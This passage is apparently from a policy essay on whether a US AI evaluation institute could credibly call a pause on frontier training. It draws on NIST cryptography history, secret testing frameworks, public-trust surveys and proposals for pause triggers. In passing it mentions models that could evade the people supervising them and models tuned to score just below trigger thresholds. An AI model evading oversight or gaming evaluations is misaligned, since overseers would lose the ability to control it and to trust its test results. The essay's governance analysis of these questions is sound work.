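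At a conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed how the back door could work. NIST kept the generator and wrote that it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to weaken commercial encryption, and The New York Times reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm the back door. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft standard.

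The case against the NSA is still circumstantial, because nobody has published *d*. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA wanted the generator for its own equipment and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. That doesn't explain why, as Reuters reported in 2013, the NSA paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used product. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a back door, which seems right.

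### The question NIST should have asked

The 2014 review collected separate reports from seven outside experts. Felten described NIST as honest but far too deferential. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialists on staff, so it relied on the NSA. One NIST employee told the experts that NIST had asked itself whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Felten added that including the generator would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been innocent, because the possibility of a back door was enough to put people off.

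Preneel was less sure of NIST's innocence. He called the agency negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit. The committee told NIST to hire more experts, use open competitions where appropriate, and be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments in response.

The AI institute could repeat this mistake without being dishonest. It has a small budget, its assigned tasks include working with the intelligence agencies, and the NSA is stronger than the institute in several of the fields the institute tests. A foreign developer who trusted everyone at the institute would still have to ask who had supplied the finding.

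### Allies reject two NSA ciphers

Because of Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA met distrust the next time it sought approval from ISO. In 2013 the agency published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power, and in 2014 the American delegation proposed them as an international standard. Menn (2017) reports in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel feared the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it could break them. "I don't trust the designers," the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told him.

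NSA officials assured ISO that they knew of no technique that would let the agency or anyone else exploit the ciphers. A dishonest designer would have given the same assurance, so it could not show whether the officials were telling the truth.

National bodies voted 15 to 8 in favour in a ballot that closed in February 2017, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The NSA then supplied a 22-page explanation of the design, which critics had wanted since 2014, but they found little new in it about security. After the agency also dropped the weaker versions, the proposal narrowly passed its next ballot, 15 to 7, but support slipped to 14 to 8 in the following one. In April 2018 the working group cancelled the project because the designers would not disclose more about how they had made their choices. The group stressed that it was not calling the ciphers insecure.

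Nobody had broken the full versions of Simon and Speck. The British delegate Chris Mitchell supported them for that reason, but he also told Menn that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent". The NSA may have lost a vote over two good ciphers. The objectors lost little, because similar ciphers already existed, and a retired NSA official told Menn that it was fair to ask whether anyone needed new ones. The distrust also had limits, since ISO published separate standards for using the two ciphers in radio tags in November 2018, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

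### Recovery, except in Beijing

In August 2015 the NSA issued a warning that resembles a pause call. It announced that it would move to codes that could withstand a future quantum computer, and advised organisations that had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait for the new codes. It gave few reasons, and cryptographers argued about its motives. Some wondered whether it had found a flaw in the curves it had promoted for years. But many of them already worried about quantum computers, and when NIST opened a competition for post-quantum codes in 2016, researchers around the world joined.

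NIST accepted 69 entries and again left outsiders to do much of the work of trying to break them. In 2022 a researcher at IBM's laboratory in Zurich broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year two researchers in Leuven broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour. NSA officials published their own view of the remaining candidates, calling this part of an effort to be more transparent.

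Chinese researchers also took part. Yuchen Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* credits Jintai Ding of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University as a co-inventor of Rainbow and of ML-KEM, which became a NIST standard. A team mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached the second round with another design.

Twelve years after the Snowden leaks, NIST had won back most of its foreign users. It finished its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and by March 2026 most of the world had begun moving to them, according to CSO Online's *Beijing wants its own quantum-resistant encryption standards rather than adopt NIST's* (2026). GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* (2025) lists among official guidance a notice in which Canada's cyber security agency "celebrates" the new standards.

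China's government chose to develop its own post-quantum standards. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited designers worldwide to propose new algorithms, and Guilin Wang (2025) posted the announcement on NIST's discussion forum. The Quantum Insider's *China Expects Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* (2026) says that finance and energy will probably adopt the standards first.

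The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program* lists resisting quantum computers and making the available algorithms more diverse among the program's aims. The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* says experts in a New Scientist report suspected two further motives, fear of American back doors and a wish for self-reliance. China had published its own national cipher in 2006, seven years before the leaks, so self-reliance probably matters at least as much as fear. Chinese researchers could inspect NIST's new standards and had helped design one, but their government still didn't want to depend on them.

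### How much of this a pause call could copy

| Case | Could outsiders check it? | Foreigners' part | Reasons published? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Yes | Designers and attackers | Yes | Worldwide use |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | All but the origin of the constants | Critics, whom NIST overruled | Not for the constants | Withdrawn |
| Simon and Speck | Yes | Voters and attackers | Late and in part | Rejected, except for radio tags |
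| Post-quantum | Yes | Designers and attackers | Yes | Wide use, but not by the Chinese state |

Outsiders' ability to check NIST's work mattered most in the two successes, and it is the hardest part for CAISI to copy. A good cipher stays secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key, so NIST could publish the whole design. But an unreleased AI model is a company's most valuable secret, and a detailed account of how it helps someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish. Outsiders can repeat CAISI's tests on Chinese open-weight models, and some have, but a warning about the most advanced American model would probably rest on tests they could not repeat.

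NIST took almost five years to standardize AES and about eight to publish its first post-quantum standards, and the algorithms earned trust by surviving attacks during those years. An institute that wanted to stop a training run might have only weeks to earn trust in its decision.

Secret testing also allows a kind of cheating that Felten described in 2014. NIST recommends certain elliptic curves, and the NSA supplied the starting numbers from which a public formula generated them. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have tried about a million starting numbers and supplied one that produced a weak curve. Felten had no evidence that the NSA did this, and Preneel reported that most experts think the curves are sound.

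An AI institute would have the same freedom on a smaller scale. Suppose it ran 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the institute published only a test that raised an alarm, outsiders could repeat it and find no error in the calculation, but they would still be misled because they wouldn't know about the other 19.

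Foreign participation of the kind AES allowed would be easier to arrange in AI testing with allies than with rivals. The British institute already tests models jointly with CAISI, so Britain could confirm a call for a pause or decline to. Chinese testers are very unlikely to get access to unreleased American models, given that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred even Anthropic's own foreign staff from using two finished ones. The AES competition also gave foreign teams, such as the Belgian one, a chance to win, while a Chinese laboratory that joined an American testing programme could hope for little more than a fair hearing.

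Publishing reasons is the easiest of the three to copy. An institute could explain what kind of danger it found, how large the effect was and why it judged that too much, without releasing the model. Lipner similarly recommended in 2014 that whenever the NSA makes a classified evaluation of a cryptographic standard, NIST should also publish an unclassified one with consistent results. But readers can't confirm that the two match. The NSA also explained its constants, saying it had generated them in "a secure, classified way", but anyone who doubted the agency had no reason to accept that explanation.

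The rejection of Simon and Speck suggests that even a checkable result may not be enough once a body has lost its reputation. Anyone could study the NSA's ciphers, but friendly governments still voted against them because of what the agency had done before. The AI institute has had no scandal of that size, but it is part of NIST, and foreign cryptographers will remember that NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG.

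Foreigners might trust a call to pause more readily, because it is a warning, whereas they lost trust in American assurances that something was safe. When NIST told people in 2013 to abandon its own generator, they had little reason to suspect a trick, and researchers joined the work the NSA called for in 2015 even though the agency did not explain its warning. But both warnings matched what many experts already believed, and no one had to give up a lead to follow them. Replacing a random-number generator takes some engineering time, but a company that halted the training of a frontier model could lose its place in the market, so it would want much better evidence first.

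### What foreigners have said about American AI tests

Little is on record about whether foreign AI developers would rely on American evaluations. The closest Chinese statements concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to American officials' accusation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on American models' answers. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) denied that Chinese companies had done this and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called the threat of sanctions a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

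In September a joint American intelligence advisory named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the claims reflected American "anxiety and double standards" and that Washington wanted to monopolize the industry (Associated Press, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

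These officials were responding to an accusation of theft, which they would probably have denied however good the evidence was. They did not discuss whether CAISI measures models correctly, but they attacked the US government's motives and complained that it treated Chinese companies differently from American ones. The Chinese government could make both complaints about a call for a pause, and CAISI's one-sided list of published reports would support the second.

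European governments' views are easier to infer from their actions than from their statements. Britain has put its name to joint results with CAISI, which suggests that it trusts the testing, or at least the part it can see. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, so it need not rely on American tests. Legislators passed that law in 2024, before the institute became CAISI, so it was not a response to the later mandate. In NIST's DeepSeek announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned that relying on foreign AI was shortsighted, and Europeans could apply the same argument to relying on American tests.

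## What the public can check, and whom it trusts

The European Commission can test an AI model itself if it doubts an American result, but American voters can't, so they have to judge the institute by its publications. In June 2026, officials worried about national security cut back those publications, so the institute's security mandate affects what the public can see as well as when the institute would call a pause.

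### An order to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which retells the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

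In practice the ban had exceptions, including the GLM-5.2 assessment and two later reports on Chinese models. All three covered hacking, one of the subjects officials were most anxious about. But according to a letter from a member of Congress, the institute stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though those results would be of no use to an attacker.

Fear of attackers doesn't explain that choice very well. Officials could reply that a report on an open-weight Chinese model reveals little, since anyone can download the model and test how well it hacks. That is a fair reason to treat open-weight models differently from unreleased American ones, but it doesn't explain the missing propaganda results. Nobody outside the government has seen the wording of the instruction.

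### A secret test with a secret threshold

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 a week earlier, on 2 June. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he told the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

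The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST, only a consulting role. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. CAISI was also missing from the list of agencies behind Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House announced in July, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). But Reuters reported in October that CAISI still plays a part in testing models before release.

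Concern for the American lead had already delayed the order. Trump withdrew an earlier version hours before a planned signing, reportedly at the urging of his former AI adviser David Sacks. According to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026), Sacks warned that the order might slow American innovation while the country was only narrowly ahead of China. An earlier draft had reportedly given the government 90 days with each model, compared with 30 in the final version. Nobody has shown that Sacks's warning caused the cut, but the warning shows that competitiveness can be an argument against even a voluntary check.

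The order says the agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and that the NSA's director makes "such a determination", but it is unclear what the director determines. Senator Budd (2026) takes this to mean that the director decides when to share results. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), takes it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. Cooley's reading fits the grammar better, because the agencies have just been told to "determine the threshold". The NSA would have a large say over sharing on either reading, since it helps to run the classified process that produces the results. The order makes no provision for sharing the results with the public.

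Cooley contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public. Under one of them, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Both a developer and its competitors can work out whether a model exceeds that threshold. Under the American order, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same threshold to every company.

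The classified process also measures only hacking ability. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or to evade the people supervising it, would not count towards the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift from AI safety towards protecting systems against attack. The order leaves open what happens if testers find something alarming during their 30 days. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, asked who would have the final say over whether a model is safe to release.

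### Two letters from Congress

Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open results help other researchers and companies. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick a sharper letter asking why CAISI had lost two directors, why it had removed documents about its testing agreements and why officials had blocked its reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that in May the department deleted a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation.

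Politicians from both parties therefore want the institute to publish more. But the reports they cite all concern Chinese models. Budd praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and most of Khanna's questions were about China. Even if Congress restored all the reporting the two men describe, voters would still learn almost nothing about the American models that a domestic-only pause would stop.

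### Sixty pages, none released

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. They met the deadline but kept the framework secret. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework. By then more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

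In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that calls itself nonpartisan, asked four government bodies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

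On 30 October Cairncross's office replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter. It lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

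The office relied on three exemptions for the seven-page document, covering classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal advice. The first is surprising because an unnamed White House official had told a reporter in August that officials weren't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) treats that remark as an acknowledgement that the framework was unclassified, and points out that the order calls for only the benchmarking to be classified.

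The official may have spoken loosely, or the document may include details of the classified test, which would justify blacking out some lines. But officials could probably have safely released one sentence naming the law they were relying on. The exemption for internal advice may protect a lawyer's memo on the subject, but the government can state its legal basis without publishing the memo.

This secrecy also makes it harder to judge neutrality between firms. The companies that saw the draft could comment on rules that would apply to them, while smaller developers who weren't invited had to depend on leaks. According to press reports that Protect Democracy cites, the framework covers closed models but not open ones. Companies that sell access to closed models might call that unfair and those that give their models away might call it sensible, but neither group can read the reasons for the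 exemption.

### Closer to the White House

The institute has also lacked a settled leader who could resist such pressure. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reports that he was removed because of his ties to Anthropic. The reports attribute this to the administration's quarrel with the company, not to concern about fairness to its rivals. That concern would have been reasonable, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's competitors, but he could have stayed out of particular cases.

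His successor was Chris Fall. A Commerce Department spokesman told The Daily Signal that Fall would help to "ensure America leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models". Fall resigned in July after three months. The department confirmed his resignation to Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026) but gave no reason. The Hill reported that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, while Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had forced him out.

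If the autumn's reports are right, the White House then moved closer to the staff, through informal reporting and a plan to transfer three senior officials. The two accounts are consistent, but neither is backed by a document or a named witness. Two former officials described the informal reporting to the Associated Press in November. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, according to ABC News's version of the story. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute.

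Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought staff could gain prominence and perhaps money by working closer to the president. Some evidence supports the second view. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Kratsios has told lawmakers that the institute would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the institute in law, suggested about $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

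Both views could be right, because the institute could gain influence inside the government while losing its ability to speak publicly. An official who can take a bad test result directly to Kratsios may stop a dangerous release that no press statement would have stopped. The public would then be safer but would have no better reason to believe the institute.

So far there is more evidence for muting. Publishing has been stopped, and in November the budget was still $10 million. Cairncross, who reportedly helped to order the stop, is one of the two men who would supervise the transferred officials. He told a senator at his confirmation hearing that he lacked a technical background in cybersecurity, though his predecessor Chris Inglis and other professionals endorsed him. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate efforts to keep the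 United States ahead. A warning that would slow American companies may now have to get past officials responsible for keeping the country ahead.

### What secrecy protects

The case for keeping some results secret is strong. The GLM-5.2 report described which kinds of hacking request the model would carry out, which is useful to security engineers but also to criminals choosing a model. A report on an unreleased American model could be worse, because it would show foreign spies which laboratory was most worth stealing from. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

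The AP compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The comparison is useful, but publishing AI test results carries a risk that publishing crash-test results doesn't. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone do it again.

The argument for secrecy gets stronger as the danger grows. Officials can safely publish a finding that a model is mediocre at hacking, but they would want to classify a finding that it can break into almost anything. The public would then see the reassuring results and miss the ones that might justify a pause.

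The institute's silence also becomes harder to interpret, because someone may have blocked a warning that staff wrote. If officials suppressed half of a neutral institute's warnings, the public would learn exactly as little from its silence as if the institute tested only half of all models. Once people knew that officials could censor an institute, its silence would be less informative even if nobody had censored it.

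### Facts that would help few attackers

Most of the information the public lacks is much less sensitive than an attack method. The table lists who could use each kind.

| Fact | What outsiders could check | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of the framework | Whether officials have the power they use | Nothing obvious |
| Models tested, with dates | Whether silence followed a test | Very little |
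| Companies taking part | Whether any large developer is missing | Very little |
| Partners with early access | Whether officials favour their friends | A list of places to steal a model from |
| Threshold for a covered model | Whether officials apply it evenly | Help in keeping a model just below it |
| Test tasks | Whether the test is sound | Practice material |
| A working attack | Whether the danger is real | The attack |

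The government could publish the first three facts without much risk. The names of companies taking part are hardly secret, since several companies have announced their own testing agreements.

It is harder to decide whether the public should know who the early-access partners are. Protect Democracy wants them named because officials could use early access to reward allies. But an unreleased hacking model might be easier to steal from a hospital or power company than from the laboratory that made it, and a published list would show thieves whom to target. Publishing the rules for choosing partners would give the public some evidence of whether the choices are fair without identifying the partners.

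General results also seem safe to publish. The institute's joint report with the British on Kimi K3 gave combined scores for the best American models without describing the attack methods. If those scores were safe to print in a report about a Chinese model, similar scores would usually be safe in a report about an American one, at least after its release. Before release, a company could fairly object that publishing scores would show rivals what its product can do.

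### Whom people say they trust

When people can't check a finding, they have to decide how far they trust whoever announces it. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries between January and April 2025 how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share across countries who trusted each was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

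Respondents therefore trusted the US somewhat more than China and much less than the EU. Nine of the 25 countries surveyed belong to the EU, which probably raised its score. China was not surveyed, so the results don't measure the views of the Chinese public, let alone those of Chinese developers.

Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 54% trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats and those who lean Democratic. A Republican had become president a few months earlier, and some people were presumably judging him more than any agency. If so, Democrats could become the more trusting group under a Democratic president, and the more willing to believe a call for a pause.

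Pew's 37% doesn't measure how many people abroad would believe an American warning. Someone who thinks Washington is too friendly to its own companies would give Pew the same answer as someone who thinks it uses safety concerns to hurt foreign competitors, but the two should react differently to a call for a pause.

Public distrust also predates the institute's competitiveness charge. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, when the institute was still the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Restoring the institute's old name and tasks would not by itself make most Americans trust the government on AI.

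In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies. 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a pause, but slowing down is much milder than stopping, and the question did not include the possibility that China would carry on.

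All three surveys took place before the stop on publishing, the secret framework and the White House reporting line. None of them asked whether people would believe a pause call from the institute. A useful survey would tell one group that the institute says American companies must stop, a second that it says every country's companies must stop, and a third that it has found no reason for anyone to stop. If people take the institute's mandate into account, they should believe the first announcement more readily than the other two. Pollsters could then repeat the questions with the institute's official tasks printed above them, to see how many people's answers change.

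## Ways to make the institute's call more believable

If a national institute is biased, a foreign one could make the call instead. But the governments that can order frontier developers to stop training are mainly those of the United States and China, and each wants its own companies to win. A country without frontier developers has less reason to favour any of them, but it usually has no power over them either. Britain and the European Union come closest to having both impartiality and power.

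### Britain's smaller stake

Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't have to protect a national champion. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the country has no general-purpose model developer of its own. That slightly overstates the case, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its owner is American.

The British institute is also better equipped than CAISI. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the funding, even counting a temporary loan to CAISI, and more than three times the staff. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' technical documents listed several vulnerabilities found by British testers but none found by CAISI.

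But the British institute can't force a company to stop. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (17 November 2026) that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A day later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of any power to demand access to models or halt their deployment. Rost adds that when a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament.

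On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that, according to Smith, would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. The law could cover a developer because a British energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a milder aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with regulations to follow. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords have also asked for an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems, though it could not be used to close data centres abroad, such as those in Texas.

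Britain has a stake in the result too. In September its AI minister told Parliament that the country should develop, deploy and benefit from the most advanced AI (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). Britain is also a customer of American AI developers. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. British officials might worry that angering an American developer would make this worse. The Commons committee hopes that Britain will earn money by exporting AI testing, which gives the country a reason to want more tests, though not necessarily more warnings.

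These interests are weaker than the American wish to stay ahead, and they don't all favour the same decision. Britain is therefore a fairly good judge of frontier models, but no company has to obey its rulings.

### Europe can close its market

The European Union has more legal power. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the Commission can demand documents and test a model. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the provider to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were due to start in August 2026.

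The Act gives the Commission power over the European market but not over a training run in California. A company could stop selling a model in Europe and keep training its successor. By Smith's figures, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in Europe, which suggests that they can already manage without European customers for a time.

The AI Office also has a dual mandate. Its official tasks include supporting AI businesses to make Europe more competitive, and Europe has a developer of its own to protect, France's Mistral. During negotiations over the Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed to let the makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves. The EU has since postponed some of the Act's obligations, and Rost notes that American opposition to regulation has influenced its priorities. A body with power over foreign companies can expect pressure from their governments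 as well as its own.

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that is closer to a neutral caller, because its experts must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides what to do, so the panel can't impose a pause itself.

### Two errors and seven remedies

If no outside body can replace the American institute, perhaps Congress or the White House could make it more trustworthy. An institute can miss a call by staying silent about a real danger, or make a self-serving call that stops foreign rivals without enough evidence. Some remedies make one of these errors less likely but the other more likely.

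| Remedy | Neutrality it mainly helps | Missed calls | Self-serving calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give promotion to another office | Between outcomes | Somewhat fewer | Somewhat fewer |
| Fix triggers in advance | Between firms, countries and outcomes | Fewer, for foreseen dangers | Fewer |
| Publish the fact of a finding | In the search | Fewer | Little change |
| Require a foreign body to agree | Between countries | More | Fewer |
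| Let a foreign body warn alone | Between outcomes | Fewer | No change |
| Make home companies stop first | Between countries | Possibly more | Fewer |
| Have independent organisations test | Between firms | Fewer | Somewhat fewer |

### A new home for the institute

Some members of Congress have discussed moving the institute from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State. According to Transformer, this is because Commerce's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety.

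Each of those departments has its own reason to care about the American lead. The War Department would see losing it as a military problem, and the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving the institute would also achieve little if it kept its current tasks.

It would be more useful to delete the instruction to help ensure American dominance of standards, and to apply the search for backdoors to every country's models. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, which already promotes exports, could take over promoting American technology. The aviation regulator's record suggests that even these changes would help only modestly, because officials would still know what their superiors wanted.

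### Triggers that nobody can move

A trigger is a test result, chosen and published in advance, that commits the institute to calling a pause. Suppose the institute had announced in early 2026 that it would call a pause for any model that completed its 32-step simulated network attack in more than five of ten attempts. In the joint British and American test that July, two American models completed the attack six and seven times, which would have met that trigger, while China's Kimi K3 completed it only once. Officials would have had to act against American companies or break a public promise.

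That example also shows how bias could still affect a trigger. An official who expected those results and wanted to protect American companies would have set the trigger at eight successes. Triggers are therefore most convincing if officials set them well before anyone knows whose model will reach them first.

The wording of the law matters as well. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress. It would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" is much more open to argument than the numbers. An official reluctant to act could accept that a model might cause thousands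 of deaths and still deny that the risk was imminent.

Any list of triggers will miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and companies may train their models to score just below a trigger's threshold, so the institute would still need discretion to call a pause when no model had crossed one. If a model did cross a threshold and the director decided against a pause, the law could require the director to explain the decision publicly.

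### Admitting that there is a finding

The institute could tell the public that a test had found something serious without explaining how to reproduce the result. For example, a law could require it to publish, within 14 days of a model's release, the dates of its tests and whether the model had met a trigger. The public could then tell whether the institute had tested the model and found nothing or hadn't tested it at all.

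Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for private testers. The company and an oversight body would receive the full findings, while the public would get a statement of what the testers examined, the overall result and its limits. Testers could also report that they had too little evidence to judge, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. Testers would have to record their plan before they began, which would make it harder to run 20 tests and publish only the one that raised an alarm.

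A bare announcement can set people guessing, as the December statement on cryptography did. The institute could reduce the guessing by naming the model and the kind of danger, even if it classified everything else.

### A second opinion from abroad

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a model had only a 20% chance of being dangerous when an institute that wanted to freeze its country's lead called a pause. If a neutral foreign body also tested every model separately, and a pause required both to agree, they would jointly flag 81 of the 100 dangerous models and 36 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a model was dangerous after a joint call would be 81/117, or about 69%.

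The same rule would make an industry-leaning institute worse. That institute caught only 40 of the 100 dangerous models on its own, and a foreign veto would reduce this to 36. Letting either body issue a warning would work better. Together they would flag 94 of the dangerous models, though they would also raise about 98 false alarms, compared with 9 from the institute alone.

A sensible arrangement would therefore let a foreign body issue a warning on its own but require that body's agreement before Washington asked other countries to stop. These figures assume the two bodies make mistakes independently. If both used the same flawed test, the second opinion would add nothing.

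The foreign body would also need access to the model. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) advises the two institutes not to share unreleased models or pre-release test results with the wider network of AI safety institutes by default. She warns that a leak could help rival countries and that companies might stop cooperating. She says the institutes could still share these with trusted allies.

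That points to Britain, which Beijing may not consider neutral. Britain belongs to the same intelligence alliance as the United States, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute's access to models may depend partly on Washington. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that British scientists were evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Testers in Singapore or Switzerland might persuade more Chinese developers, but American companies have less reason to give them access.

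### Home companies stop first

Washington could also promise to stop American companies before asking anyone else to stop. In the threshold model, a domestic-only pause cost a lead worth 100, while a general pause preserved a lead worth 40. Suppose these effects build up evenly over time, and American companies stop alone for a fraction *f* of the pause before everyone else joins. The total loss is then

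L = 100*f* − 40(1 − *f*) = 140*f* − 40

This is zero when *f* = 2/7. In a seven-month pause, American companies would stop alone for two months and then everyone would stop for five. The country would neither gain nor lose ground overall, so the call threshold would be the neutral 5% no matter how much weight officials put on the lead.

The result depends on foreign companies joining. Suppose w = 1, foreign companies have only an even chance of joining after two months, and American companies stay stopped either way. The expected loss is then 50, and the threshold rises to 10%. Officials who doubted that China would follow would therefore wait for stronger evidence.

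Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to choose exactly how many months a pause should last. With a lead of perhaps 90 days, it would be hard to persuade Washington to pause alone for two months. Even a pause of a few weeks would give up some of that lead, and it would give foreign developers better evidence of sincerity than another speech.

### Private testers

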